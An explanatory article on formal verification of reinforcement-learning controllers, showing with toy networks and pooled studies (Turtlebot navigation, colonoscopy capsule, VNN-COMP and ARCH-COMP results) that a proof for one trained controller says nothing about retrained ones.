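# What Verifying One Trained Reinforcement Learning Controller Proves About Others

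## What a proof about one trained controller says

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a precisely stated requirement. Engineers have long applied it to computer chips and conventional software. Over the past decade, researchers have extended it to neural networks, including those trained by reinforcement learning to steer robots, vehicles and aircraft. A proof covers every input in a stated set, even an infinite one, while testing shows only how the network behaves on the inputs tested.

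Suppose a team trains a small neural network to drive a warehouse robot, and a verification program proves that the network never chooses to move forward when an obstacle is directly ahead. Later, the team trains a second network with the same code, simulator and settings, changing only the random seed. The second network scores as well as the first in simulation. Does the proof apply to it too?

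A proof that one trained controller is safe does not show that a second one is, because the proof concerns only the first network's weights. The second network may well be safe, but nobody has proved anything about it yet.

### Controllers, seeds and training recipes

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. At each step a *controller* (many papers call it a *policy*) receives an observation, such as a set of laser distance readings, and picks an action. The environment, usually a simulator, returns the next observation and a number called the *reward*. The learning algorithm adjusts the controller to collect more reward over time. In deep reinforcement learning the controller is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights, the thousands or millions of numbers that determine its output for each input.

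Training involves pseudo-random choices, such as the initial weights and the exploratory actions. The *seed* is the number that fixes these choices. Everything else about training (algorithm, network architecture, reward, environment, settings, stopping rule) makes up the *training recipe*, and all the controllers that one recipe can produce form a *family of models*. Training programs also save the weights from time to time. Each saved version, or *checkpoint*, has its own weights, so it counts as a separate network in a proof.

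### The verification problem

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes the problem as a triple: a trained network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of unsafe outputs. Its running example resembles the warehouse robot. A network turns laser readings and the goal's position into three scores, y₀ for forward, y₁ for left and y₂ for right, and the robot takes the action with the highest score. X contains the readings for an obstacle straight ahead and all readings within the sensor noise of them. Y contains every output in which y₀ is the highest score. The network satisfies this *property* if no x in X gives f(x) in Y.

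A *verifier* is a program that tries either to find a *counterexample*, meaning an x in X for which f(x) lies in Y, or to prove that none exists. Most verifiers report SAT (for "satisfiable") when they find a counterexample and UNSAT when they prove there is none, so UNSAT is the desired result. Often a verifier runs out of time and reports neither, which is not evidence either way. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives the scoring rules of the field's annual contest: ten points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, zero for a timeout, and minus 150 for a wrong answer.

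Constraint solving is one way to get a verdict. Many controllers use ReLU neurons, which output max(z, 0), so each neuron either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. Once the solver assumes one of these two cases for every neuron, the network is a linear function, and standard methods can check whether any input in X then produces an output in Y. The number of combinations doubles with each neuron. Good solvers rule out most of them early, but the problem is NP-hard, and in the worst case the running time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

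The other main technique propagates bounds. The verifier starts with the range of each input and computes, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain every value each neuron can take. The result is an over-approximation that contains every possible output and usually some impossible ones. If it does not overlap Y, the property holds. If it lies entirely inside Y, every input violates the property. If it partly overlaps Y, the result is inconclusive, and the verifier splits the problem into smaller pieces and repeats the computation on each.

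A toy network shows how this works. It has one input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden neurons, h₁ = max(x, 0) and h₂ = max(−x, 0). Its output is m = h₁ + h₂ − 1.5, the margin by which the score for "forward" exceeds the best score for turning, so any m of zero or more is unsafe. Each hidden neuron lies between 0 and 1, so adding the bounds puts m between −1.5 and 0.5. That range includes unsafe values, although no real input produces them, because the two neurons are never both positive. Splitting the input range at zero fixes one neuron at 0 in each half, which lowers the upper bound on m to −0.5 and proves the property. The strongest current verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines much tighter bounds than these with the same kind of splitting.

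A SAT result alone doesn't show how large the violating region is. Some tools therefore try to find all the inputs in X that lead to Y, which is even harder. Marzari and colleagues compared methods on an aircraft collision-avoidance network. An exact method took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate one found 90.5% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds, with a small error.

Many verification algorithms use exact real arithmetic in their reasoning, but processors round numbers. The organisers of VNN-COMP 2025 found inputs that violated a property on one type of hardware but not on another. In 2026 they checked every submitted counterexample in one fixed software environment, which makes borderline verdicts reproducible, although they still depend on the machine.

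### One decision or a whole trajectory

The robot's requirement is a *single-step property*. It constrains one decision but not what happens next. A *closed-loop property* constrains the trajectories that the controller and environment produce together. For example, it may require the state to lie outside the set of collision states at every later time t, from every starting state in a set X₀.

The single-step property and freedom from collisions do not imply each other. A robot that never drives forward at an obstacle straight ahead can still hit a shelf while turning. And if a network violates the single-step property on an input that the robot never meets in operation, all the robot's trajectories may still be free of collisions.

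Closed-loop requirements can be more elaborate than "never collide". *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) explains how temporal logic expresses them by adding operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Its example is an office robot that must visit two offices repeatedly, never enter the conference room while it is busy, and eventually reach the break room. Model checking tests every possible execution of a discrete model against such a formula, and either confirms that the formula holds or returns an execution that violates it. Falsification only searches for a violation, so failing to find one does not prove that the formula holds.

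For a system that moves continuously, tools compute reachable sets. They take the set of all starting states, apply the controller and the equations of motion to it, enclose the result, and repeat for the next time step. The slack in each enclosure carries into the next, so over a long trajectory the enclosure can grow until it touches the unsafe states even though no real trajectory does.

### Probabilities and the induced Markov chain

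Some controllers choose actions at random, and some environments respond at random. The natural requirement is then a limit on a probability, for instance that the chance of a collision stays below one in a thousand. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) gives a small example with four states, A to D. In state A, the action "up" leads to B with probability 0.2 and to C with probability 0.8, while "down" leads to C with probability 0.4 and to D with probability 0.6. The chance of reaching D has no definite value until the rule for choosing between actions is specified.

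In state A, the trained controller picks "up" with probability 0.3 and "down" with probability 0.7. "Up" leads to B with probability 0.2 and to C with 0.8, while "down" leads to C with 0.4 and to D with 0.6. Multiplying and adding gives the probability of each next state: 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for B, 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52 for C, and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 for D. Repeating this for every state the controller can reach yields the *induced Markov chain*, which is the complete probabilistic behaviour of this controller in this modelled environment. A model checker, in this case Storm, then computes the probability of any event of interest.

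The chain describes only one controller. If a second training run produced a controller that picks "up" in A with probability 0.9, the chance of moving to D would be 0.06 instead of 0.42, and Storm would have to check a different chain. A proof must also specify the rule that turns the network's outputs into actions, because the same weights can give different results under different rules. Gross and Spieker trained one controller, with one seed, on a simplified version of the video game Crazy Climber. When the controller always took its most probable action, the probability of a collision was 0. When it drew its actions at random from the probabilities it had learnt, the probability of a collision was 1.

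Their method only queries the network, so the network can be any size, but it needs a finite list of discrete states. The Crazy Climber analysis with random actions covered 40,960 states in 1,313 seconds. For continuous states, *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) groups similar states together and computes an upper bound on the probability of failure within k steps, valid for every starting state in a given set. With a three-hour limit, the analysis reached 20 steps for a bouncing ball, 7 for a car keeping its distance and 6 for an inverted pendulum. The best bound for the car was 0.031, so the true probability could be anywhere from zero to 0.031.

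### The missing quantifier

All these proofs share a form. Write θ for the weights of a network and f_θ for the function that the network computes with them. A successful single-step verification of a controller with weights θ₀ establishes that

for all x in X, f_θ₀(x) is not in Y.

Now let Θ be the set of all weights that a training recipe can produce, across all seeds. To say that the recipe yields safe controllers is to claim that

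for all θ in Θ and for all x in X, f_θ(x) is not in Y.

The first statement is one instance of the second. It implies only that *some* θ in Θ is safe, meaning that the recipe can produce a safe controller. This is worth knowing, but it does not establish that all, or even most, θ in Θ are safe. A single counterexample in one controller, however, is enough to refute the universal claim.

Suppose retraining changes the toy network's weight on h₁ from 1 to 1.6 and leaves the rest alone, so that m = 1.6h₁ + h₂ − 1.5. At x = 1 the margin is now 0.1, and the robot drives forward. The old proof was correct, but it used the old weight of 1 to get an upper bound of −0.5 on the margin over the right half of the input range. With a weight of 1.6, that bound is 0.1. The two networks still choose the same action on about 97% of the input range, so an average score could easily fail to show the difference.

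A verifier receives a file of weights and a property to check, with no information about training. In the survey by Marzari and colleagues, each of the six formal problem definitions starts from one or more trained networks. The taxonomy sorts methods by whether they are formal or probabilistic, how many steps they cover and how strong their guarantee is, but not by anything about the training run. This is reasonable, since the aim is to check a given product before release. However, a claim about a family of controllers needs something extra, such as separate proofs for a whole pool of them or a proof in which the weights range over a certified region.

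### Wrong models and incomplete properties

A verified controller can also fail for reasons unrelated to retraining. These failures are a separate issue from the proof covering only one trained controller.

A closed-loop proof may not hold for the real robot if its model of the environment is wrong. The proof relies on equations for how the robot moves, and the real robot may have worn tyres or a heavier load. The way the loop is modelled also matters. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), which gives the results of an annual comparison of closed-loop tools, includes a controller for a single pendulum. Three tools modelled the controller as updating its output at fixed intervals and proved that it met the requirement. A fourth tool, immrax, can only model the controller as acting continuously, and under that assumption it found a violation with the same weights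 and requirement.

The other is an incomplete property. The warehouse team's proof covers forward moves with an obstacle straight ahead. It doesn't cover obstacles that approach from the side or readings from a broken sensor, because both are outside X.

A better simulator and a longer list of properties would narrow both of these gaps for the first controller, but they would prove nothing about the second, whose weights no verifier has yet examined. Even a proof that covered every controller in the family would still depend on the model and the property being right.

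### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The limit matters less in practice when a new proof takes little effort, because the team can then verify the new controller too.

Verifying each retrained controller separately takes little computing time if the networks are small and the properties cover a single step. A standard test set, ACAS Xu, consists of 45 networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft to avoid collisions, each with 300 neurons and five inputs. Each network handles part of one task, so they are not reruns of a recipe with new seeds, but the first four properties are checked separately on every network, as a careful team would do with reruns. Those checks and six others make 186 queries. When researchers first attempted them, some took seconds, others took days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, as Ladner and colleagues report, three tools solved all 186 with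 a limit of 116 seconds per query, giving 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. If a team's queries were no harder than these, checking four properties on a hundred retrained controllers would take at most 13 hours on one machine.

Larger networks can be harder to verify, but size only loosely predicts difficulty. The same competition included image classifiers with up to 138 million parameters. In one set of experiments, α,β-CROWN attempted 60,000 proofs that small changes to an image do not alter its classification, on six networks trained to be provably robust. It reached the 1,000-second limit on 2,994 of these proofs. The share of timeouts was 6.6% for one of the networks and 14.3% for a wider version of the same architecture.

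Verifiers also have bugs. In the main track, the fourth-place tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, gave one. The second-place tool, Vibecheck, whose developers had an AI model write the code, gave none. The organisers eventually want to require tools to output proofs for their UNSAT verdicts.

Closed-loop verification lags well behind. The 2026 comparison by Sasaki and colleagues covered four tools and 12 benchmark problems, and no controller had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. In one problem, which bears directly on retraining, a robot must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal within six seconds. The problem comes with two controllers of the same architecture, both trained by reinforcement learning. The "standard" one comes from ordinary training, and the "robust" one from training that updated the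 weights on whole sets of states at a time.

| Tool | Standard controller | Robust controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | proved in 412 s | proved in 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | proved in 135 s | proved in 22 s |
| JuliaReach | could not prove | proved in 7.6 s |
| immrax | no result reported | proved in 33 s |

Both controllers are safe in this model, but CORA took about 180 times as long to prove this for one as for the other. The controllers came from two training recipes, not two seeds of one recipe, so the comparison does not measure how much proof time varies from seed to seed. It does show that proof time depends on the weights as well as on the architecture and the task, so a team cannot assume that its verifier will work on the next controller because it worked on the last.

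Some problems remain unsolved. A controller for docking a spacecraft, also trained by reinforcement learning, has only two hidden layers. It must keep the spacecraft under a speed limit that depends on the distance to the target. Simulations suggest that it does, but no tool has proved this for the full set of starting states. CORA's enclosure of the possible trajectories grows explosively over the 40 seconds, and JuliaReach proved the property only with the range of starting velocities halved. On a quadrotor problem, CORA needed 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach almost an hour.

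For the warehouse robot's single-step property, the team can answer its question by running the verifier again, probably for a few minutes. For a closed-loop property, rerunning the verifier may take an hour of computing, require another round of expert tuning, or produce no verdict. It also covers only controllers that already exist. Someone who has to approve a training recipe before the next run, or approve a robot that will keep learning in service, needs a claim about controllers that nobody has trained yet.

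## Why repeated training runs give different controllers

A training recipe fixes the algorithm and the task but leaves many small choices to a pseudo-random number generator, so a new seed changes all of them at once. To measure the effect of each kind of choice separately, Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, controlled every source of randomness in an implementation of deep Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate the future reward of each action. They trained it on the Atari game Breakout. When they fixed every source, repeated runs produced identical weights. They then varied one source at a time.

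### Sources of variation

Every run starts from random initial weights. Training changes them in small steps, so runs that start with different weights usually end with different weights. The learner also sometimes acts at random to discover which actions earn reward. In this experiment it always did so at first, and 10% of the time after a million frames. The environment can add randomness too. In one version of Breakout, the game repeated the previous action a quarter of the time, whatever the learner chose. The algorithm also stores its past experience and learns from small random samples of it, called minibatches, whose contents and order differ between runs.

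Hardware adds variation that isn't part of the algorithm. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the sum. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor (GPU) does thousands of operations in parallel and may combine the results in a different order each time.

Nagarajan and colleagues trained five networks for each row of this table:

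| What varied between runs | Mean final score | Standard deviation, as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0% |
| Initial weights | 108.6 | 43.6% |
| Exploration | 126.9 | 16.9% |
| Environment | 29.0 | 37.7% |
| Minibatches | 132.8 | 6.7% |
| GPU arithmetic | 126.5 | 12.4% |

Five runs on one game are too few to rank the sources, and the environment row comes from the harder version of the game. But even with the same initial weights and random choices, rounding alone spread the final scores by 12%.

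Removing one source of randomness may not reduce the variation between runs much while others remain. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a small test on language models, which learn from a fixed body of text. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Either source alone therefore produced about nine tenths of the spread seen with both. The literature review in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) also describes the effects of different sources as non-additive.

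### How small differences grow

A reinforcement learning controller collects its own training data, and its current weights affect what it collects, so small differences between runs can grow. An image classifier learns from the same pictures whatever its current weights are.

Suppose two runs of the warehouse robot differ only by a rounding error. They choose the same actions until they reach a junction where "left" and "right" have almost equal scores, and the error makes one run choose left and the other right. The robots now pass different shelves and store different experience. The next weight updates use this experience, so the two controllers disagree in more places and their data diverge further. Nagarajan and colleagues call this the cascading effect. In their GPU group, rounding differences took tens of thousands of steps to lead to different actions.

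The mathematics of policy gradient methods, a large class of reinforcement learning algorithms, shows what this feedback leaves unlearned. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, give the formula behind them. The direction in which training moves the weights θ is

Σₛ μ(s) Σₐ (∂π(a|s)/∂θ) Q(s, a).

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the controller takes action a in state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected reward after it does. The factor μ(s) measures how often the current controller visits s, with later visits counting for less. If the controller never visits a state, μ(s) is zero and the state contributes nothing to the update. The network still outputs an action there, but that action results from the initial weights and from updates made for other states.

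Safety properties often concern states that a controller rarely visits during training. For example, a robot that has learnt to stop in good time is rarely a few centimetres from an obstacle, so as its driving improves, it learns less about what to do there.

### Two controllers with the same reward

A toy example makes the problem exact. A robot observes one number x, its distance to an obstacle. It moves forward by 0.1 whenever f(x) is above 0 and otherwise stays where it is. Training always starts it at a distance between 0.3 and 1. Two runs produce these networks, where ReLU(z) means max(z, 0):

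- Network A: f(x) = ReLU(x − 0.25) − 0.01
- Network B: f(x) = ReLU(x − 0.25) + ReLU(0.1 − x) − 0.01

The extra term in B is zero whenever x is 0.1 or more, so the two networks give the same output at those distances. Both move the robot forward when x is above 0.26. The last move leaves it above 0.16, where both networks stop it. From a start of 1, for example, each robot takes eight steps and stops at 0.2. The two robots therefore visit the same distances, all above 0.16, and earn the same reward under any reward function.

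Network A satisfies the property "never move forward for x in [0, 0.2]", because its output is −0.01 throughout that range. Network B violates it at every distance below 0.09. At x = 0, its output is 0 + 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09, so the robot drives forward while touching the obstacle.

A closed-loop proof that covers only the starting states used in training would hold for both networks, because neither robot gets closer than 0.16 from those states. But if someone places a box at a distance of 0.05, Network A outputs −0.01 and the robot stays put, while Network B outputs 0.04 and the robot drives into the box.

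More training on the same starts would not repair B. Write both networks as

f(x) = ReLU(x − 0.25) + c · ReLU(0.1 − x) − 0.01,

with c = 0 for A and c = 1 for B. The derivative of f with respect to c is ReLU(0.1 − x), which is zero at every distance the robot visits. If exploration never takes the robot closer than 0.1 either, ordinary gradient training leaves c at its initial value. The property holds only when c is at most 0.1. If the seed drew c evenly from between −1 and 1 and the rest of the network came out the same, 45% of runs would violate the property, and all of them would have the same score.

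Starting some episodes close to the obstacle would allow the training algorithm to correct c. That is easy in this example, which has one input, but a real robot may have dozens of laser readings, and no practical set of starting positions covers all their combinations.

### Underspecification

The usual name for this problem, *underspecification*, comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently elsewhere. They distinguish this from a flaw in the training data that pushes every model towards the same mistake. Two identically trained models should share that kind of defect, so checking one would reveal a good deal about the other. With underspecification,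 the defect may appear with some seeds and not others.

The clearest experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained from different random initial weights. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on the ordinary test set, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the same images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary test poorly predicted accuracy on the pixelated images, so a team could not find the robust copies by picking those with the highest ordinary test scores. Even on the ordinary test, two copies with almost equal accuracy gave different answers for 16% of the images.

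Those models were classifiers, but Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found similar disagreement among controllers. They trained two algorithms on 18 simulated control tasks with ten seeds each. Returns were high, but action probabilities differed widely between runs. On a task where a simulated cheetah has to run, one controller began with a small hop, another began by walking, and a third took a medium hop and then a larger jump.

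Hussing and colleagues also propose a remedy that makes the controller's choices more random wherever two internal estimates of future reward differ, which keeps separate runs from settling early into different behavior. It reduced the divergence between runs about a hundredfold with little loss of reward. The strictest setting lowered one algorithm's return by about 5% and the other's by more than 10%.

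For verification, though, their measure of similarity is incomplete because it averages disagreement only over the states that the trained controllers visit. Networks A and B agree perfectly on those states, so they would count as identical under this measure. Consistent runs should make debugging and testing easier, but they do not show whether a property holds in states that none of the runs reaches.

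### Different weights with the same behaviour

Two networks can also have very different weights but compute exactly the same function. One cause is *permutation symmetry*. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list of weights but not the output. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys this and related symmetries.

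Network A, written with c = 0, has two hidden units. One computes ReLU(x − 0.25) and has an outgoing weight of 1. The other computes ReLU(0.1 − x) and has an outgoing weight of 0. Swapping the units changes their incoming weights, offsets and outgoing weights, which are six of the seven numbers that define the network. The seventh number, the final −0.01, stays the same.

The function is unchanged, so the property still holds. The straight-line distance between the swapped copy's list of numbers and A's is about 3.2. Network B, which violates the property, is only 1 away from A. A network with c = 0.11 also violates it, though just barely, and is 0.11 away.

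A layer of d units has d! such orderings, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) explains, or about 10⁸⁹ for 64 units. ReLU networks also have a scaling symmetry, so doubling a unit's incoming weights and offset and halving its outgoing weights does not change the output. The distance between two controllers' weights therefore does not measure how differently they behave, and a team cannot tell from the size of a weight change whether a retrained controller is still safe.

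### How much runs vary in practice

Researchers have mostly measured how reward varies between runs. In an early experiment, Henderson and colleagues trained a simulated cheetah ten times with one algorithm, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. The two averages differed by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.0016), even though both groups were trained the same way. Because this was only one split, it doesn't establish how often such differences occur.

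In a larger study, *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) ran two common algorithms, PPO and SAC, with 100 seeds on each of 59 control tasks. They measured the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile runs as a share of the possible range of scores. Near the end of training, on 21 tasks that suited a comparison, the gap averaged 33% for PPO, 25% for SAC, and 11% for TD-MPC, which also learns a model of its environment. In their supervised learning experiments, the gap never exceeded 5%. On a pendulum swing-up task, about 30% of PPO runs failed outright.

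Some training recipes vary much less. *MLToolBench* (2026) reports success rates of 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8% for three reinforcement learning runs that started from the same fine-tuned language model, which removes the variation in initial weights. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) describes seed variance as small in offline reinforcement learning, where the controller learns from stored data and so cannot influence what it sees, but the average variances still correspond to standard deviations of about five to seven percentage points in success rate.

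Controllers trained on the same stored data can still differ. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), four copies of a robot-arm model called SmolVLA learnt from the same 50 demonstrations and succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 of ten trials. They differed mainly in whether the arm started moving. Some of the variation was measurement noise, since the same checkpoint scored differently when tested again. For another model in the study, the differences between seeds were no larger than chance could explain.

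A careful test of one trained model can mislead about the training recipe that produced it. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to decide whether to speak up in a group conversation. To test whether its decisions depended on its written reasoning, they cut the reasoning off halfway or replaced it with filler text, and counted how often the decision changed. A positive result means that keeping half the real reasoning preserved more decisions than filler did. Three training runs with the same reward but different seeds gave estimates of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each was statistically significant on its own, but the second had the opposite sign from the other two. More test conversations would have made each estimate more precise, but only for the model tested. Mendi and Bent conclude that a claim about a reward needs repeated training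 runs.

None of these experiments verified a safety property, so they do not show what share of controllers would pass. A narrow spread of rewards does not imply a high pass rate either, since A and B earn the same reward but do not both pass.

### What a fixed seed reproduces

A team can sometimes get the same controller from repeated training runs by fixing the random seed. In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) built a drone simulator that advances in lockstep with the learning algorithm. Five training runs with one seed gave identical weights at every checkpoint, so a proof about one of those networks applies to all five. Five runs with different seeds had no checkpoint in common, and their final returns had a standard deviation of 7% of the mean.

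Fixing the random seed is often not enough to make training repeatable. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) notes that GPU scheduling in Isaac Gym, a popular robot simulator, can make runs diverge even with a fixed seed. In *Beyond Model Capacity*, Lin, Yeh and Kao (2026) trained a share-trading PPO agent five times with the same seed on the same device. Its returns ranged from 83 percentage points below those of buying and holding to 307 points above. That covers 70% of the range they found across 100 different seeds. Forcing the GPU to do its arithmetic in a fixed order makes the runs repeatable but slows training. The result may still depend on the machine. Nagarajan and colleagues got different learning curves when they ran the same deterministic program on two computers with different GPUs and software versions.

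Fixing the seed reproduces one model at best. Controllers trained with other seeds vary as much as before, and if the team changes the reward or the simulator, retraining with the same seed does not preserve the old weights. A team can reasonably try several seeds and deploy a controller that passes verification, but the proof covers only that controller.

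## Pools of trained controllers verified one by one

Finding out what share of a recipe's controllers satisfy a property requires training many of them and verifying each one. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) did this with 780 controllers for a small wheeled robot. All 780 did well in simulation, but only two passed all six checks.

### 780 controllers for one robot

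The robot, a Turtlebot 3, has to reach a target without a map. Its controller receives seven laser distance readings, spaced 30 degrees apart across the robot's front, plus the direction and distance of the target. Two hidden layers of 16 ReLU neurons turn these nine numbers into three scores, and the robot takes the action with the highest score: move 5 cm forward, turn 30 degrees left or turn 30 degrees right. The network has 483 weights and biases. During training, the reward at each step was three times the progress towards the target, minus 0.001, with 1 point added for arriving and 1 point subtracted for a collision.

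Amir and colleagues used three algorithms. DDQN learns to estimate the future reward of each action, Reinforce adjusts action probabilities directly, and PPO combines the two and limits how far each update can change the controller. For each algorithm, the pool contains five checkpoints from each of 52 seeds. They kept only models with a success rate of at least 96% during training.

Three of the six properties concern collisions in a single step. In one, the laser reading straight ahead is between 13.5 and 18.5 cm, and the other six readings are at least 20 cm, which leaves room to turn. The target can be in any direction. The controller must not choose "forward" on any such input. In the other two, the obstacle is 30 degrees to the left or to the right.

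The remaining three rule out endless turning on the spot. A robot that turns right and then left is back where it started, with the same readings, so a deterministic controller repeats the two turns forever. A robot can also loop by turning the same way 12 times, which makes a full circle. To find these loops, the verifier joins two or 12 copies of the network, one for each step. The spacing of the lasers equals the turning angle, so each turn shifts every reading to the neighbouring sensor and adds only one new reading. This lets the verifier link the copies without a model of the room.

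With the verifier Marabou and a limit of 12 hours per query, Amir and colleagues ran 4,680 queries. Each cell gives the number of controllers that violated the property, then the number that passed, out of 260:

| Property | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collision, obstacle ahead | 248 / 12 | 254 / 6 | 197 / 63 |
| No collision, obstacle to the left | 259 / 1 | 255 / 5 | 196 / 64 |
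| No collision, obstacle to the right | 258 / 2 | 252 / 8 | 207 / 53 |
| No alternating loop | 260 / 0 | 145 / 115 | 214 / 45 |
| No full circle to the left | 56 / 77 | 5 / 185 | 26 / 198 |
| No full circle to the right | 56 / 61 | 120 / 97 | 30 / 198 |

Of the 780 controllers, 752 (96%) violated at least one collision property: all 260 from DDQN, 256 from Reinforce and 236 from PPO. The two controllers that passed all six properties came from PPO.

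The PPO column shows that a property proved for one controller may not hold for another. If a team had proved the first property for one of the 63 PPO controllers that passed, then picked another at random from the remaining 259, the second would have had a 76% chance of violating it. The two controllers would have had the same architecture, reward and algorithm, and similar success rates.

No algorithm was best on every check. PPO controllers passed the collision checks most often, but Reinforce controllers were less prone to alternating loops. When Reinforce controllers got stuck in full circles, they turned right in 96% of the violations. The other two algorithms showed no such bias.

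The full-circle results are less certain because many of those queries timed out. Collision queries usually took seconds and alternating-loop queries took minutes, but the 12-step full-circle queries often ran for hours. All the timeouts were full-circle queries, and they made up 9.6% of all queries. More than half of DDQN's full-circle queries gave no verdict, so its true violation rate on them could be anywhere from 22% to 73%.

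A pass also proves less than the property's wording implies. Amir and colleagues counted a collision violation only if the score for "forward" beat both other scores by a set margin: 0.042 for DDQN, 1.904 for Reinforce and 4.821 for PPO. They chose these margins to make algorithms with differently scaled outputs comparable. Each margin is larger than 75% of the gaps between the best and second-best scores that they sampled from that algorithm's controllers. But the robot takes the highest-scoring action however small its lead, so a PPO controller could pass and still drive at an obstacle when "forward" leads by only 4. The table therefore gives an upper bound on the number of controllers that never make the forbidden move.

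The two remaining controllers differ in how cautious they are. Amir and colleagues varied the distance of an obstacle straight ahead and used the verifier to find when each controller would move forward. The less cautious one may move forward once the obstacle is slightly over 0.42 metres away, while the other never does when it is closer than 0.88 metres. A controller that keeps so far away takes longer routes and may fail to reach a target close to an obstacle.

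Further training can also undo a property. For each seed, the researchers looked for cases in which an earlier checkpoint satisfied a full-circle property and a later one violated it. They counted 21 for DDQN, 10 for Reinforce and one for PPO, and timeouts may have hidden others. PPO's low count fits its design, which keeps successive updates small.

The researchers also ran controllers on a physical Turtlebot and confirmed that the ones the verifier had flagged behaved badly. They summarise these tests in a video but do not give a failure rate.

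A search for violations that took less computation would have been misleading. Amir and colleagues tried a gradient attack, which starts from one input and repeatedly changes it in the direction that raises the score of the forbidden action. It found 1,421 collision violations, while the verifier found 2,126. It also made DDQN look much safer than Reinforce, finding violations in 52% of DDQN queries and 86% of Reinforce queries. The verifier found violations in 98% of queries for both.

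### Constrained training for colonoscopy

In a second experiment, the controller steers a simulated camera capsule through a colon. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation* (Corsi, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) reduces each camera image to a four-by-four grid of brightness values. A bright edge means the wall on that side is close. The four properties require that when one edge of the grid is bright (0.8 to 1) and the rest is darker (0 to 0.6), the controller never steers towards the bright edge.

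The researchers compared ordinary PPO with L-PPO, a constrained version. L-PPO adds a cost of 1 for every time step in which the capsule touches the wall, and training tries to keep the total below a threshold, here 500. They trained 5,000 policies from different random initial weights on the hardest of four colon models. They then selected the best 300 for each method, judged by how often the capsule reached the end and how rarely it hit the wall, and verified them. The table gives the number that violated each property:

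| Method | Up | Down | Left | Right | Passed all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 300 | 246 | 80 | 167 | 0 |
| L-PPO | 221 | 198 | 53 | 161 | 3 |

Controllers trained with either method reached the end of every colon model in all trials, so none of this would have shown up in success rates. The constraint reduced violations of all four properties, though only slightly for "right". It limits average contact over a whole journey but not what the controller does in any particular state, so most L-PPO controllers still failed at least one property. Corsi and colleagues suggest that the PPO controllers all failed "up" because they rarely encountered that situation in training.

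One of the three safe controllers took shorter routes than PPO through three of the four colons, so safety did not reduce performance in those three. The study took place entirely in simulation.

### Verified pools from 2026

More recently, in *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) found the same gap between scores and proofs in decision-tree controllers, which choose an action through a series of threshold tests. In one task, the controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They verified 12 trained trees for this task, each in a full and a pruned version. Across these 24 policies, the average reward was 496 out of 500, with a standard deviation of 9. The number of steps for which the verifier could prove safety varied far more, with a mean of 64 and a standard deviation of 22.

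They also picked six other policies with near-maximal reward and tried to prove each one safe for 200 steps. None passed, and one proof stopped after 27 steps. Some of the proofs may have failed because of over-approximation or a lack of memory, but the researchers found real episodes that failed for two of the trees. For one of these, only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states led to a failure, so a test of 1,000 episodes would have about one chance in 8,000 of including one. Earlier, in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Corsi, Amir and colleagues had checked the five best PPO agents from a pool of more than 250 that differed only in seed. They found violations in all five, although none had collided in 100 trials.

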